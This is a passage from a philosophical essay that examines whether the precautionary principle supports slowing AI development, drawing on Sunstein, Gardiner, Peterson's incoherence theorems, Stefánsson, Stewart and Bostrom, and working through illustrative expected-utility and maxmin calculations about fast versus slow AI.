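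The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial because, he says, nobody demands absolute proof before taking precautions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people have often demanded it, using gaps in the evidence to argue against regulation. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that even a weak version restricts how governments may decide. Under such a version, a government may not delay action until it can complete a standard cost-benefit analysis if that analysis needs probabilities nobody has.

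Stronger versions require action, and some also reverse the burden of proof. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote one such version at the 1998 Wingspread conference. Under it, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity must show that it is safe. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, summarizes the popular form of the idea as "until safety is established, be cautious."

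Reversing the burden of proof would require a developer to meet a set standard of evidence that a model is safe, but not to prove it with absolute certainty, which nobody could do. The standard matters more than who has to meet it. Having to show that a product is safe before selling it also gives a company a reason to test it. If the company may sell the product until someone else proves it harmful, it has a reason not to look too closely.

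*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty based on a similarly strong form of precaution. It argues that governments should set limits well below the point where danger might begin, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. This makes uncertainty a reason to stop early, whereas the Rio Declaration only rules it out as an excuse for inaction.

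Steel's own version recommends nothing until people specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a response. If the evidence that an activity could cause the harm meets that standard, people should respond in the stated way. For AI, one person might choose the death of a tenth of humanity as the harm, a mechanism that many researchers find credible as the standard of evidence, and mandatory testing by independent auditors as the response. Another could keep the same harm but require experimental evidence and respond with a worldwide halt. Both could say they were applying the precautionary principle, so asking whether "the" principle supports slowing AI is not very informative.

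To stop people from filling in the parts however they like, Steel requires them to be in proportion, which means two things. The first is consistency: a version must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. Suppose a town bans anything that might conceivably cause cancer. It must then stop chlorinating its water, since the by-products of chlorine might. If the town also bans anything that might conceivably spread disease, it may not leave the water untreated either. Steel would have the town demand better evidence before acting, but only as much better as it takes for the contradiction to disappear. (Critics say that slowing AI runs into the same trouble, because delay has dangers of its own.)

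Steel's other requirement is efficiency, which means choosing the least costly of the precautions that a given version of the principle consistently recommends. If three months of testing would meet the safety target as well as a five-year pause, the principle supports only the testing. An advocate of a long pause therefore has to show that less costly measures would not meet the target.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

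Some philosophers have tried to make the principle precise by identifying it with maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with an option worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice, set three conditions for using it:

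- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle, under which people should avoid the worst case when all the conditions hold and the threats are realistic. He imagines someone choosing between two options. With the first, the person either receives $100 or gets shot. With the second, they either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. But if the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million, the first option might well be better.

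Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes may be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Critics may dispute any of these claims, but Gardiner regards that as a merit of the principle, because they can see what to argue about. People who disagree about applying the principle to AI can likewise argue about whether AI meets each condition.

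### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI comes close to meeting the condition on probabilities. Informed people's estimates for the same catastrophe differ at least fivefold, and there is no record of past cases to show who is right. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with medicines and workplace safety, where regulators generally know the harms from experience and can estimate their likelihood statistically. But evidence can still limit the range of probabilities when there is no reliable estimate. In the example of fast and slow AI, the chance of a catastrophe under fast development is between 0.1% and 5%. Maxmin expected utility uses these limits, which maximin ignores, so it fits this kind of case better.

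A government may also be unable to list everything that could go wrong. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a choice between a well-understood option and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is. In one version of the paper's approach, the chooser gives surprises a weight and estimates how much better the safe option would do if one occurred. Suppose that fast AI leads by 6 on everything the chooser can list, and that surprises get a weight of 0.05. Slow AI then comes out ahead if it would do better by more than 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 when a surprise occurs. This argument for precaution works only if the surprises of fast AI are worse on balance than those of slow AI. AI's supporters expect many of its surprises to be pleasant,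 which a list of known risks cannot disprove.

Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic, which rules out alien invasions, but it doesn't have to be likely. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a similar requirement, says that scientific arguments can make a threat plausible even when people think it will almost certainly never happen. An AI catastrophe probably passes this test, since many researchers in the field take it seriously and can describe how it might happen. The experts in Field's survey who see AI as a controllable tool would disagree, because they doubt the mechanism as well as its probability.

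People could hardly accept extinction, but Rawls's conditions also require the option that maximin picks to guarantee a tolerable minimum. Slowing AI does not guarantee one, because it can still end in catastrophe. Only the permanent ban rules that out, and only if everyone obeys it. Gardiner's principle therefore does not directly support slowing AI. It supports never building the most capable systems, or pausing until someone can show that they are safe.

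The condition on forgone gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. A permanent ban would give up everything that advanced AI might provide. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer cares more than "very little" about that, especially if they have the disease. The gains and losses may also be of the same kind. Gardiner's gambler weighs a life against $50, but a society that bans AI may be weighing the lives that a catastrophe would take against the lives that new medicines would save.

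Defenders of the principle can say that the gains need only be small compared with the catastrophe. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition roughly this way, holding that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. AI may meet the condition on this reading, but the condition then adds nothing to Rawls's requirement that the rejected options have terrible outcomes. If every gain counts as small next to something terrible enough, the condition on gains holds whenever the stakes are high, and Gardiner's principle would recommend giving up almost anything to avoid an extreme and realistic threat.

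A temporary slowdown comes closer to meeting this condition, because it postpones most of the gains instead of giving them up. Even an enthusiast would think three months of testing sacrifices little, except perhaps one who is seriously ill. In the example, though, slowing AI sacrifices 20 out of 100, which is harder to call very little. Anyone who wants to use Gardiner's principle therefore faces an awkward trade-off. Short delays come closest to meeting the condition on gains but leave a catastrophe possible, while a permanent ban gives up the most but might remove the danger.

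Who gains and who bears the danger may also matter. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that the benefits of risking a climate catastrophe would go almost entirely to the affluent people who take the risk, while poorer people would bear most of the danger. If AI's profits went mainly to a few companies while everyone bore the danger, the profits those companies would lose by slowing down would be a weak reason to accept the danger. The argument is weaker when the gains would spread widely, as with cheaper medical care. It rests on fairness, so it would apply even if everybody knew the odds.

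### Sunstein on acting without probabilities

Sunstein asks what regulators should do when they face Knightian uncertainty and the precaution is costly. He starts with break-even analysis, which may avoid the problem. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, even if they can't say which figure in that range is most likely. Regulators can also use this method to reject a precaution. If a new technology would cost society $500 million and provide benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, they should not ban it.

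Break-even analysis shows that the choice between fast and slow AI depends on whether p is above or below 3.6%. The range for p includes values on both sides of that point, so researchers would have to determine which side p is on before the analysis could settle the choice.

Where break-even analysis fails, Sunstein thinks maximin is sometimes defensible. One objection he considers is that the argument for maximin is trivial, because people who could remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for a dollar would hardly need a principle to justify paying. Sunstein accepts that the argument is safest when precaution is nearly free, and that disputed policies rarely are. He says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Anyone who wants to use maximin for AI must therefore defend it where Rawls's condition on gains fails.

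A second objection, which economists made to Rawls, is that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Nobody sensible would turn down a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life because of a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one. Sunstein answers that this example gives probabilities, while maximin is meant for people who don't know them. But he concedes that the objection can succeed when people know the chance is small. If the chance of a terrible outcome is somewhere between 0.02% and 0.05%, it could be absurd to give up everything else to avoid it.

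Economists such as Milton Friedman deny that anyone lacks probabilities, because every choice can be read as if the chooser had assigned some. Sunstein replies that an observer could work out probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. Similarly, a government's decision to go ahead with AI is not evidence that the danger is small.

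The strongest objection, according to Sunstein, is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about the odds, such as that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. If that is true of AI, the argument for maximin doesn't apply in its original form. Sunstein replies only that cases of pure uncertainty do arise, and that people are living with some of them now.

He also points out that a society faces many possible catastrophes at once. If it spends all it can afford on eliminating one, it may have nothing left for a danger that is terrible but not catastrophic and has a 90% chance of happening. This is a serious problem for a principle that considers one threat at a time. A government that wants to slow AI on precautionary grounds should be able to say how it would apply the same principle to engineered viruses and nuclear war, and whether it could afford to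 act on all three.

Sunstein suggests a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It weighs how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other against how much people would lose by avoiding it. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, maximin would require a ban, but the loss is too small to justify one. Precaution is more reasonable when the worst case is far worse and the sacrifice is modest.

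On this basis he gives qualified support to strong protective measures, which he considers reasonable when nobody knows the chance of a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among such cases. Even if the precautions prove excessive, they will at least give people peace of mind. On this argument, a government may be cautious but doesn't have to be. The argument also doesn't favor slowing AI over other precautions, since stricter security or a reliable way to shut systems down may protect people at a lower cost.

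Past uses of the argument are a reason for some modesty. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power, but Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. A danger that seems unquantifiable when a technology is new may look ordinary after decades of use. But nobody had that experience when these technologies were new, and an AI catastrophe might leave no one to learn from it.

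### The charge of incoherence

Maximin ranks fast and slow AI equally because it ignores how likely the catastrophe is. A natural fix is to prefer whichever policy is less likely to cause one. This rule would favour slow AI at every value of p in the range, so a government wouldn't need to know p. It would only need to be confident that slowing AI makes a catastrophe less likely.

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the precautionary principle can be part of a rational method of choosing. He proved two theorems to show that the principle contradicts other requirements that most people would accept, not that it contradicts itself.

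The first theorem concerns a simple version of the precautionary principle, which says that the policy with the lower chance of catastrophe is better and that two policies with the same chance are equally good. Suppose two policies each have a 3% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everyone. The second has a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 2% chance of killing everyone. The simple version implies that the policies are equally good, although the second is plainly worse. An advocate of precaution can avoid this result by dropping the claim that equal chances make policies equally good, as Stewart, who later generalised the theorem, acknowledges.

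The second theorem is harder to escape because it uses a much weaker version of the principle. Of two policies that could cause equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the less dangerous one, but only if the chances are not negligible and one policy is *sufficiently* more likely to cause a catastrophe than the other. Peterson thought that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject this. He proved that it conflicts with three other conditions taken together:

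- Preferences put all the options in a consistent order.
- An option is not preferred to another that does at least as well in every possible state of the world.
- Some increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be exactly offset by a better chance of ordinary benefits.

The last of these, which Peterson called the Archimedean condition, causes the trouble. For example, suppose a government is considering how long to delay advanced AI, that a 9-year delay reduces the value of success to 80, and that the chances of a catastrophe are as follows.

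| Delay | Value if all goes well | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 80 | 1.0% |
| 6 years | 87 | 1.4% |
| 3 years | 94 | 1.8% |
| None | 100 | 2.2% |

If the government ranks policies strictly by their chance of catastrophe, it must choose the 9-year delay, even if the chances differed by only one in a billion and AI developed without delay would end all disease. Under this rule, no benefit can justify a higher chance of catastrophe.

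The word "sufficiently" is meant to prevent this. Suppose a difference in danger counts as sufficient only if it is at least one percentage point. The principle then allows the government to decide that getting AI three years sooner is worth an extra 0.4 points of danger, and so to prefer a 6-year delay to a 9-year one, 3 years to 6, and no delay to 3 years. If its preferences are consistent, it must also prefer no delay to the 9-year delay. But the danger differs by 1.2 points between those two, so the principle requires the opposite preference.

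This version of the argument follows Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), which proves a stronger theorem than Peterson's. Besides the principle and a technical condition, the theorem assumes only that some increase in danger can be made up for and that preferences are transitive. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers no delay to 3 years and 3 years to 6 also prefers no delay to 6. Stefánsson uses AI research as an example of a trade-off that people already accept. Most people who know that scholars have warned of catastrophe still endorse the research, because they want safer roads and more accurate medical diagnoses.

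### Can advocates of precaution escape?

Steel replied to Peterson that people who reason without numbers cannot say when a benefit *exactly* offsets a danger. Suppose someone can rank outcomes only as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and the evidence for them only as strong, some or minimal. This person has no sensible way to say how much more evidence of an excellent outcome would exactly balance a little more evidence of a catastrophe. Steel is probably right about that, but the theorem doesn't depend on exact balance. Stefánsson needs only the assumption that a benefit can sometimes *at least* make up for a danger. A person can be sure that a free holiday is worth more than a stubbed toe without knowing how many stubbed toes it is worth.

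Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejected the Archimedean condition. He argued that the principle is based on the idea that a catastrophe is different in kind from ordinary outcomes, so no increase in ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater chance of one. On this view, the theorem shows only that refusing all such trade-offs is inconsistent with the Archimedean condition, which requires accepting some.

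This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. The government would have to choose the longest delay in the table, whatever it gave up, and would then have to ask why it shouldn't delay for another century. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, makes a similar objection to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed something close to an absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity. Every option carries some slight risk of extermination, so an absolute ban would rule out every option. Steel himself notes that defenders of the principle often dismiss absolutist readings as unfair distortions.

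Boyer-Kassem also objected that Peterson's version considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. Suppose, for illustration, that one method kills the repair team in a single scenario with a 10% chance, while the other kills it in five scenarios with a chance of about 4% each. The second method is twice as dangerous, but Peterson's version recommends it because 4% is less than 10%. Stefánsson replies that the five scenarios have the same result and should count as one. He admits that the problem remains when the fatal outcomes differ, so he limits the principle to cases with a single possible catastrophe. A general principle should still give acceptable answers in those simple cases, which include the table of delays.

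Finally, he objects that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes. Many advocates of precaution think the principle matters most when people can't. For example, scientists did not foresee that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The encyclopedia reports a similar complaint from the economist Alan Randall, who says that Peterson tests the principle in conditions that suit ordinary risk management and so, unsurprisingly, finds that ordinary risk management does better.

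This objection only partly defends the principle in the case of AI, because applying the principle requires comparing how likely a catastrophe is under each policy, not listing the ways one could happen. If a government can't make even that comparison, the theorem doesn't apply, but a rule that favours the safer policy can't tell it whether to slow AI either. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could deal with each of Boyer-Kassem's objections. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, was not persuaded.

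Stewart tried to settle the dispute by removing the assumptions that critics disliked. His theorems don't require all events to be ranked by likelihood, so they cover a government that has only a set of priors. They also allow for values that people cannot compare. Peterson assumed that a chooser ranks all the options, but Stewart assumed only that the chooser can say which options on a given list are acceptable. A person torn between patriotism and pacifism may be unable to rank enlisting against refusing, but may still find both acceptable.

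Even so, the conflict remains. Stewart replaces the Archimedean condition with the claim that, in at least one pair of policies, the sufficiently more dangerous one is still acceptable. Under the weak precautionary principle, no such pair exists. Stated this way, the theorem is almost obvious, and Boyer-Kassem had already noticed that the two ideas conflict directly. But the theorem shows that the two sides disagree about whether any benefit can justify a substantial increase in the chance of catastrophe, rather than about uncertainty or incomparable values.

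Someone who answers "never" can accept Stewart's theorem without difficulty, but still has to explain what to do about small increases, which can add up to a substantial one, as they did in the table. Steel told Stefánsson that he reads such results as a list of the standard principles that a defender of precaution must reject. This position is consistent, although rejecting transitivity is a lot to ask.

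### A limit on danger

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to set a fixed limit on danger instead of comparing policies. Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 2% chance of catastrophe. Of the policies in the table, it would rule out developing AI without delay and could choose any of the three delays. Stefánsson shows that such a rule can keep preferences transitive.

It creates a different difficulty. Suppose that three companies each apply to release an AI system, and each system has an independent 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each is well below the limit, so a regulator who considers the applications separately approves them all. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

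1 − 0.991³ ≈ 2.7%,

which is over the limit. Nothing about the systems has changed, and they don't make one another more dangerous. To apply the limit safely, the regulator would have to consider at once every system that anyone might ever propose. Stefánsson makes the same point about farm chemicals, and says that the task is obviously not feasible. A regulator could give each company a share of a total allowance, as governments do with pollution, but would then have to decide how many future companies to leave room for.

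To apply a limit, people also have to know whether the probability is above or below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for the proposal to take precautions against an AI system's suffering if the probability that it is sentient is high enough. The proposal is meant for people who are deeply uncertain, but it depends on the probability they are uncertain about. A 2% limit on the risk of catastrophe has the same problem when the evidence allows anything from 0.1% to 5%. The government could treat the limit as exceeded whenever any acceptable prior puts the risk above 2%, but then the result would depend only on the most pessimistic one.

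### Weighing trade-offs first

Stewart suspects that the contradiction arises because people try to weigh trade-offs and take precautions at the same time. The two-step procedure he discusses first uses E-admissibility to weigh the trade-offs, then uses maxmin expected utility to pick the most cautious of the remaining options. This keeps a government from adopting, as a precaution, a policy whose trade-offs are bad on every reasonable view of the odds.

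With p between 0.1% and 5%, the permanent ban is worth 0 and slow AI is worth at least 53. The government therefore discards the ban at the first step, even though it is the only option with no chance of catastrophe, and chooses slow AI over fast AI at the second. Paul Bartha, Steel and others have explored the opposite order, in which people avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected utility afterward. If the government followed that order strictly, it would choose the ban without considering AI's benefits.

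Stewart presents his order as a way to make precaution acceptable to people who believe in expected utility, and concedes that firm believers in precaution may prefer the reverse order. Some people will dislike both orders because each gives its first step absolute priority. They may think that a very large gain in safety should justify a policy that is, on every prior, slightly worse than the best one. As far as Stewart knows, nobody has yet stated such a view precisely and consistently.

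How much his first step restrains precaution depends on the evidence. If the range for p ran up to 20%, slow AI would be worth −28 at p = 20% and fast AI −120. The ban would then be the best option on some acceptable priors, so it would survive the first step, and it would win the second because its worst case is 0. The proposal therefore keeps precaution moderate only when people can rule out the most pessimistic estimates. Experts disagree widely about AI, so much of the argument will be about which estimates to rule out.

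Stewart cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that precaution should rest on giving more weight to worse scenarios, even when their probabilities are known, rather than on ambiguity aversion. Suppose a government is certain that p is 3%. Fast AI then has an expected utility of 67 and slow AI about 64. If the government doubles the chance of catastrophe in its calculation, as a crude way of giving it more weight, fast AI falls to 34 and slow AI only to about 48. On this view, a government could have a reason to slow AI even if every expert agreed on the odds.

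## Does caution also forbid slowing AI?

A government that slows AI as a precaution also takes risks by waiting. People may die of diseases that AI would have cured. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may strike before AI can help prevent it, and a less careful developer may build the most capable systems first. A rule that forbids developing AI quickly because it might end in catastrophe may therefore also forbid slowing it, since slowing it might end in catastrophe too.

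### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all." This form requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. Regulation can endanger those things too, so the principle also forbids the regulation it requires. Sunstein made the same case at book length in *Laws of Fear* (2005). *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) gives the example of genetically modified crops. Growing them might harm the environment, but giving them up might leave people in poor countries hungry.

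The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar argument about catastrophes in 2002. His target, as Turner and Hartzell describe it, was a "catastrophe principle" under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough for precautions. Manson compared it to Blaise Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because disbelief might bring eternal suffering. An old reply is that God might punish people who believe only to be safe. In the same way, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe of its own. Slowing AI, for example, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped the next plague. A defender could exempt precautions that might themselves be catastrophic, but any precaution might be, so the principle would never apply.

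The choice between fast and slow AI has the same problem. A world without advanced AI could still destroy itself in a nuclear war, so the worst outcome of a permanent ban is −1,000, the same as for fast and slow AI. Under maximin, all three options therefore rank equally. The ban ranked first earlier only because it was assigned a value of 0 whatever happened. Gardiner's principle no longer applies, because it requires an option with a tolerable guaranteed minimum, and the ban was the only option that appeared to have one.

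Sunstein thinks people overlook all this because they look at only part of the situation. They feel losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. For example, someone used to people dying of cancer may not count a delayed cure as a loss. But these habits can also favour speed, since a kind of disaster that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind. They help explain why people miss dangers, but they can't be used to tell which dangers are larger.

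### Lives that faster AI might save

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the best-known recent case against delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That condition is ordinary ageing and disease. In Bostrom's simplest model, going ahead raises the life expectancy of people now alive even if the chance that AI kills them is as high as 97%. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if AI ended ageing. Going ahead then gives them more expected years unless the chance of death exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

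That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it is of little use for judging a short delay. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If earlier AI would have prevented all these deaths, a one-year delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that each extra year of safety research would cut the risk by about one point, which would be just enough. In the example of fast and slow AI, slowing cuts the danger by 2.5 points if p is 5%, which would justify a delay of just over three years. If p is 0.1%, the reduction would justify about three and a half weeks.

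These figures exaggerate the harm of delay. Even very effective new drugs would need trials and factories, and many people die today of conditions that doctors already know how to treat. Governments could also slow the most capable systems while leaving narrower medical AI alone. And some delay is often best in Bostrom's models. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

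A larger dispute is over whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that there is no hurry to develop molecular nanotechnology, another transformative technology, because if it works, people can have it for billions of years. A ten-year delay would shorten a billion-year future by one part in a hundred million, but it could deprive an 85-year-old of everything AI medicine had to offer. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation and most of humanity would have no such choice about AI.

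### Other catastrophes that AI might avert

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, attributes to five speakers the view that superintelligent AI could protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes and responds to a bolder version, which holds that people should work now on making superintelligence safe and leave it to solve their other problems. On this view, slowing AI means facing those problems for longer without its help.

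How much danger that adds depends on which threats people have in mind. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Cause | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
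| AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The familiar dangers add up to about 0.3% per century, or 0.03% over a ten-year delay. Even a modest improvement in AI safety would outweigh that risk. But subtracting AI from Ord's total leaves about 7%, most of it from new technologies such as synthetic biology, which is about 0.7% per decade if spread evenly over the century. These numbers are one person's judgement and are no more certain than the estimates for AI.

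It may also be a mistake to assume the danger is spread evenly over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* distinguishes state risks, such as asteroids, which build up for as long as people live with them, from step risks, which arise when a new technology arrives. A cheap method of designing deadly viruses would be a step risk, and the danger from it would depend mainly on whether safe AI arrived first. Delaying AI could do great harm if it reversed that order, but might do almost none if the order stayed the same. Slowing AI could also postpone the viruses, if AI is what makes them easy to design.

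The full 0.7% counts against a ten-year delay only if fast AI would have removed all these dangers as soon as it arrived. The AI would have to be safe, and the people who controlled it would have to use it to remove these dangers.

### A less careful rival

Someone who wants to build safe superintelligence has to work out both how to build it and how to make it safe. A careless competitor can skip the second problem and may therefore finish first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares this with nuclear fusion, which countries used in bombs in the 1950s but still can't use to generate electricity. The comparison is weak, because a fusion power station isn't a bomb with added safety features, but the worry doesn't depend on it.

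Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one a 6% chance. If the careful developer has an 80% chance of finishing first, the overall danger is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%.

Now the careful developer's government orders a slowdown. This halves the developer's own risk to 1% but reduces its chance of finishing first to 50%. The danger becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%.

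The slowdown has made the careful developer safer but the world more dangerous. If a treaty slowed both developers equally and halved both risks, the danger would fall to 1.4%. The danger from rivals is therefore an argument only against slowing down alone. Tomasik accepts that the risk of other developers getting ahead limits how cautious anyone can be, but recommends coordination similar to arms control rather than an arms race.

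History gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly went on developing them. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. AI might be easier to monitor than biological weapons, since the largest systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. It might also be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, since people can copy software.

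### Fast and slow AI with dangers on both sides

The original example assumed that slowing AI halves the danger and adds none. Suppose instead that delay adds a probability d of a catastrophe from other causes or from a careless rival. Each added percentage point of danger replaces a success worth 80 with a catastrophe worth −1,000, so it costs slow AI 10.8. The expected utility of slow AI is now

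slow: 80 − 540p − 1,080d.

Fast AI is still worth 100 − 1,100p. With p at 5%, slow AI is worth 53 − 1,080d and fast AI 45. Maxmin expected utility therefore switches to fast AI once the evidence allows d to exceed

8 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 0.0074, or 0.74%.

| Highest value of d that the evidence allows | Lowest expected utility of slow | Lowest expected utility of fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 45.0 | Slow |
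| 0.03% | 52.7 | 45.0 | Slow |
| 0.7% | 45.4 | 45.0 | Slow, barely |
| 1% | 42.2 | 45.0 | Fast |
| 2% | 31.4 | 45.0 | Fast |

The figure of 0.7% for a ten-year delay is almost exactly the value of d at which the choice changes. But it comes from Ord's best guesses, while maxmin uses the highest value consistent with the evidence. Anyone who accepts Ord's figures should probably allow that d could be 1% for a ten-year delay, and would then choose fast AI. For a three-year delay, the same figures give only about 0.2%, and d would have to be more than three times that to change the choice.

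Maxmin thus favours whichever policy has the less bad worst case, so either side can try to win by persuading the government that the other policy's worst case is worse. If opponents of delay persuade it that d could be 1%, supporters can reply that p could be 10%, and d would then have to exceed 3.3% for maxmin to favour fast AI. The government can apply the same standard of evidence to both numbers. If it counts a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe because nobody has ruled it out, it can't leave out a 1% chance of a disaster during the delay just because nobody has proved it.

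Even cautious people may disagree about which option is the precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate would do some harm to land animals, and it might save the lake, fail, or be unnecessary. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, treating the lake could end at −17 and leaving it alone at −12. The maximin choice is therefore to leave it alone, but the minimax regret choice is to treat it, because the regret from failing to save a lake that could have been saved is 7, while the regret from a useless treatment is only 5. Slowing AI resembles the treatment because it has a downside and may not work.

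### How to choose when both options are dangerous

According to the economist Alan Randall, Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk triggers the precautionary principle, and that acting and not acting are usually about equally dangerous. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats, and many require some evidence. That answers Manson, because a made-up story about a lost vaccine is no reason to do anything.

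Limiting precaution to credible dangers doesn't settle the argument about AI, because the main dangers of delay are credible too. People certainly die of disease, and engineered pandemics and careless rivals are at least as easy to imagine as an AI that escapes control. Turner and Hartzell also point out that the more evidence a principle requires before it applies, the less useful it is when evidence is scarce, which is when people wanted to use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) defends taking superintelligence seriously although people can hardly conceive of it, noting that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. The same reasoning supports taking unfamiliar dangers of delay seriously.

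Randall's other suggestion is to count dangers on both sides, so that a precaution never raises the overall threat. This also satisfies Steel's requirement that a version of the principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends. Defenders add that the two sides are seldom equal, and cite a collection of case studies in which regulators acted too late. The collection is weak evidence because its editors chose cases of late action. A collection of useful products that regulators delayed for no good reason would suggest the opposite.

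Once a government counts the risks on both sides, it can look for precautions that lower p without raising d much. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from a risky activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, and repairing it afterward. A ban on advanced AI is abstention, and it gives up the protection AI would offer against other dangers. Better security at AI companies makes harm less likely and may cause very little delay. Some measures could reduce both p and d. For example, stockpiles of protective equipment would help in a pandemic whether or not AI helped cause it.

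It also matters which mistakes people can undo. In discussing climate change, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people waste money on precautions, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and survival becomes very difficult. She thinks justice requires avoiding the nightmare, even if nobody knows how likely it is. A government that slows AI needlessly can speed it up again, but nobody can reverse extinction. However, slowing AI could also do irreversible harm, since people may die waiting for a cure and a rival may gain a permanent lead. McKinnon's comparison therefore carries over to AI fairly well if d is tiny, but not if d is large, because then both choices risk a nightmare.

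Some defenders of precaution hold that governments have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them. On this view, a death that AI causes matters more than a death it would have prevented. Sunstein would probably call this loss aversion. It is also unclear who does the harm, since a government that permits AI only allows a developer to cause a catastrophe, and one that forbids AI may stop someone from curing the sick.

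Tomasik would weigh both sides by expected value, without any special rule that presumes harm. If one pesticide has a 90% chance of causing cancer and another 40%, regulators shouldn't treat both as certain to cause it. Tomasik still favours going slowly with transformative technology, because the harm could last so long. Caution about AI can therefore have sources other than the biases Sunstein describes.

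### Would a cautious person want to prevent extinction?

So far, caution has meant wanting to avoid extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) questions this for people who judge the future by its total happiness. Survival is also risky, since humanity might last a billion years in misery.

The argument uses Buchak's theory, which gives worse outcomes extra weight, so it concerns risk aversion and not ambiguity aversion. An outcome's weight is

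R(chance of that outcome or a better one) − R(chance of a better one),

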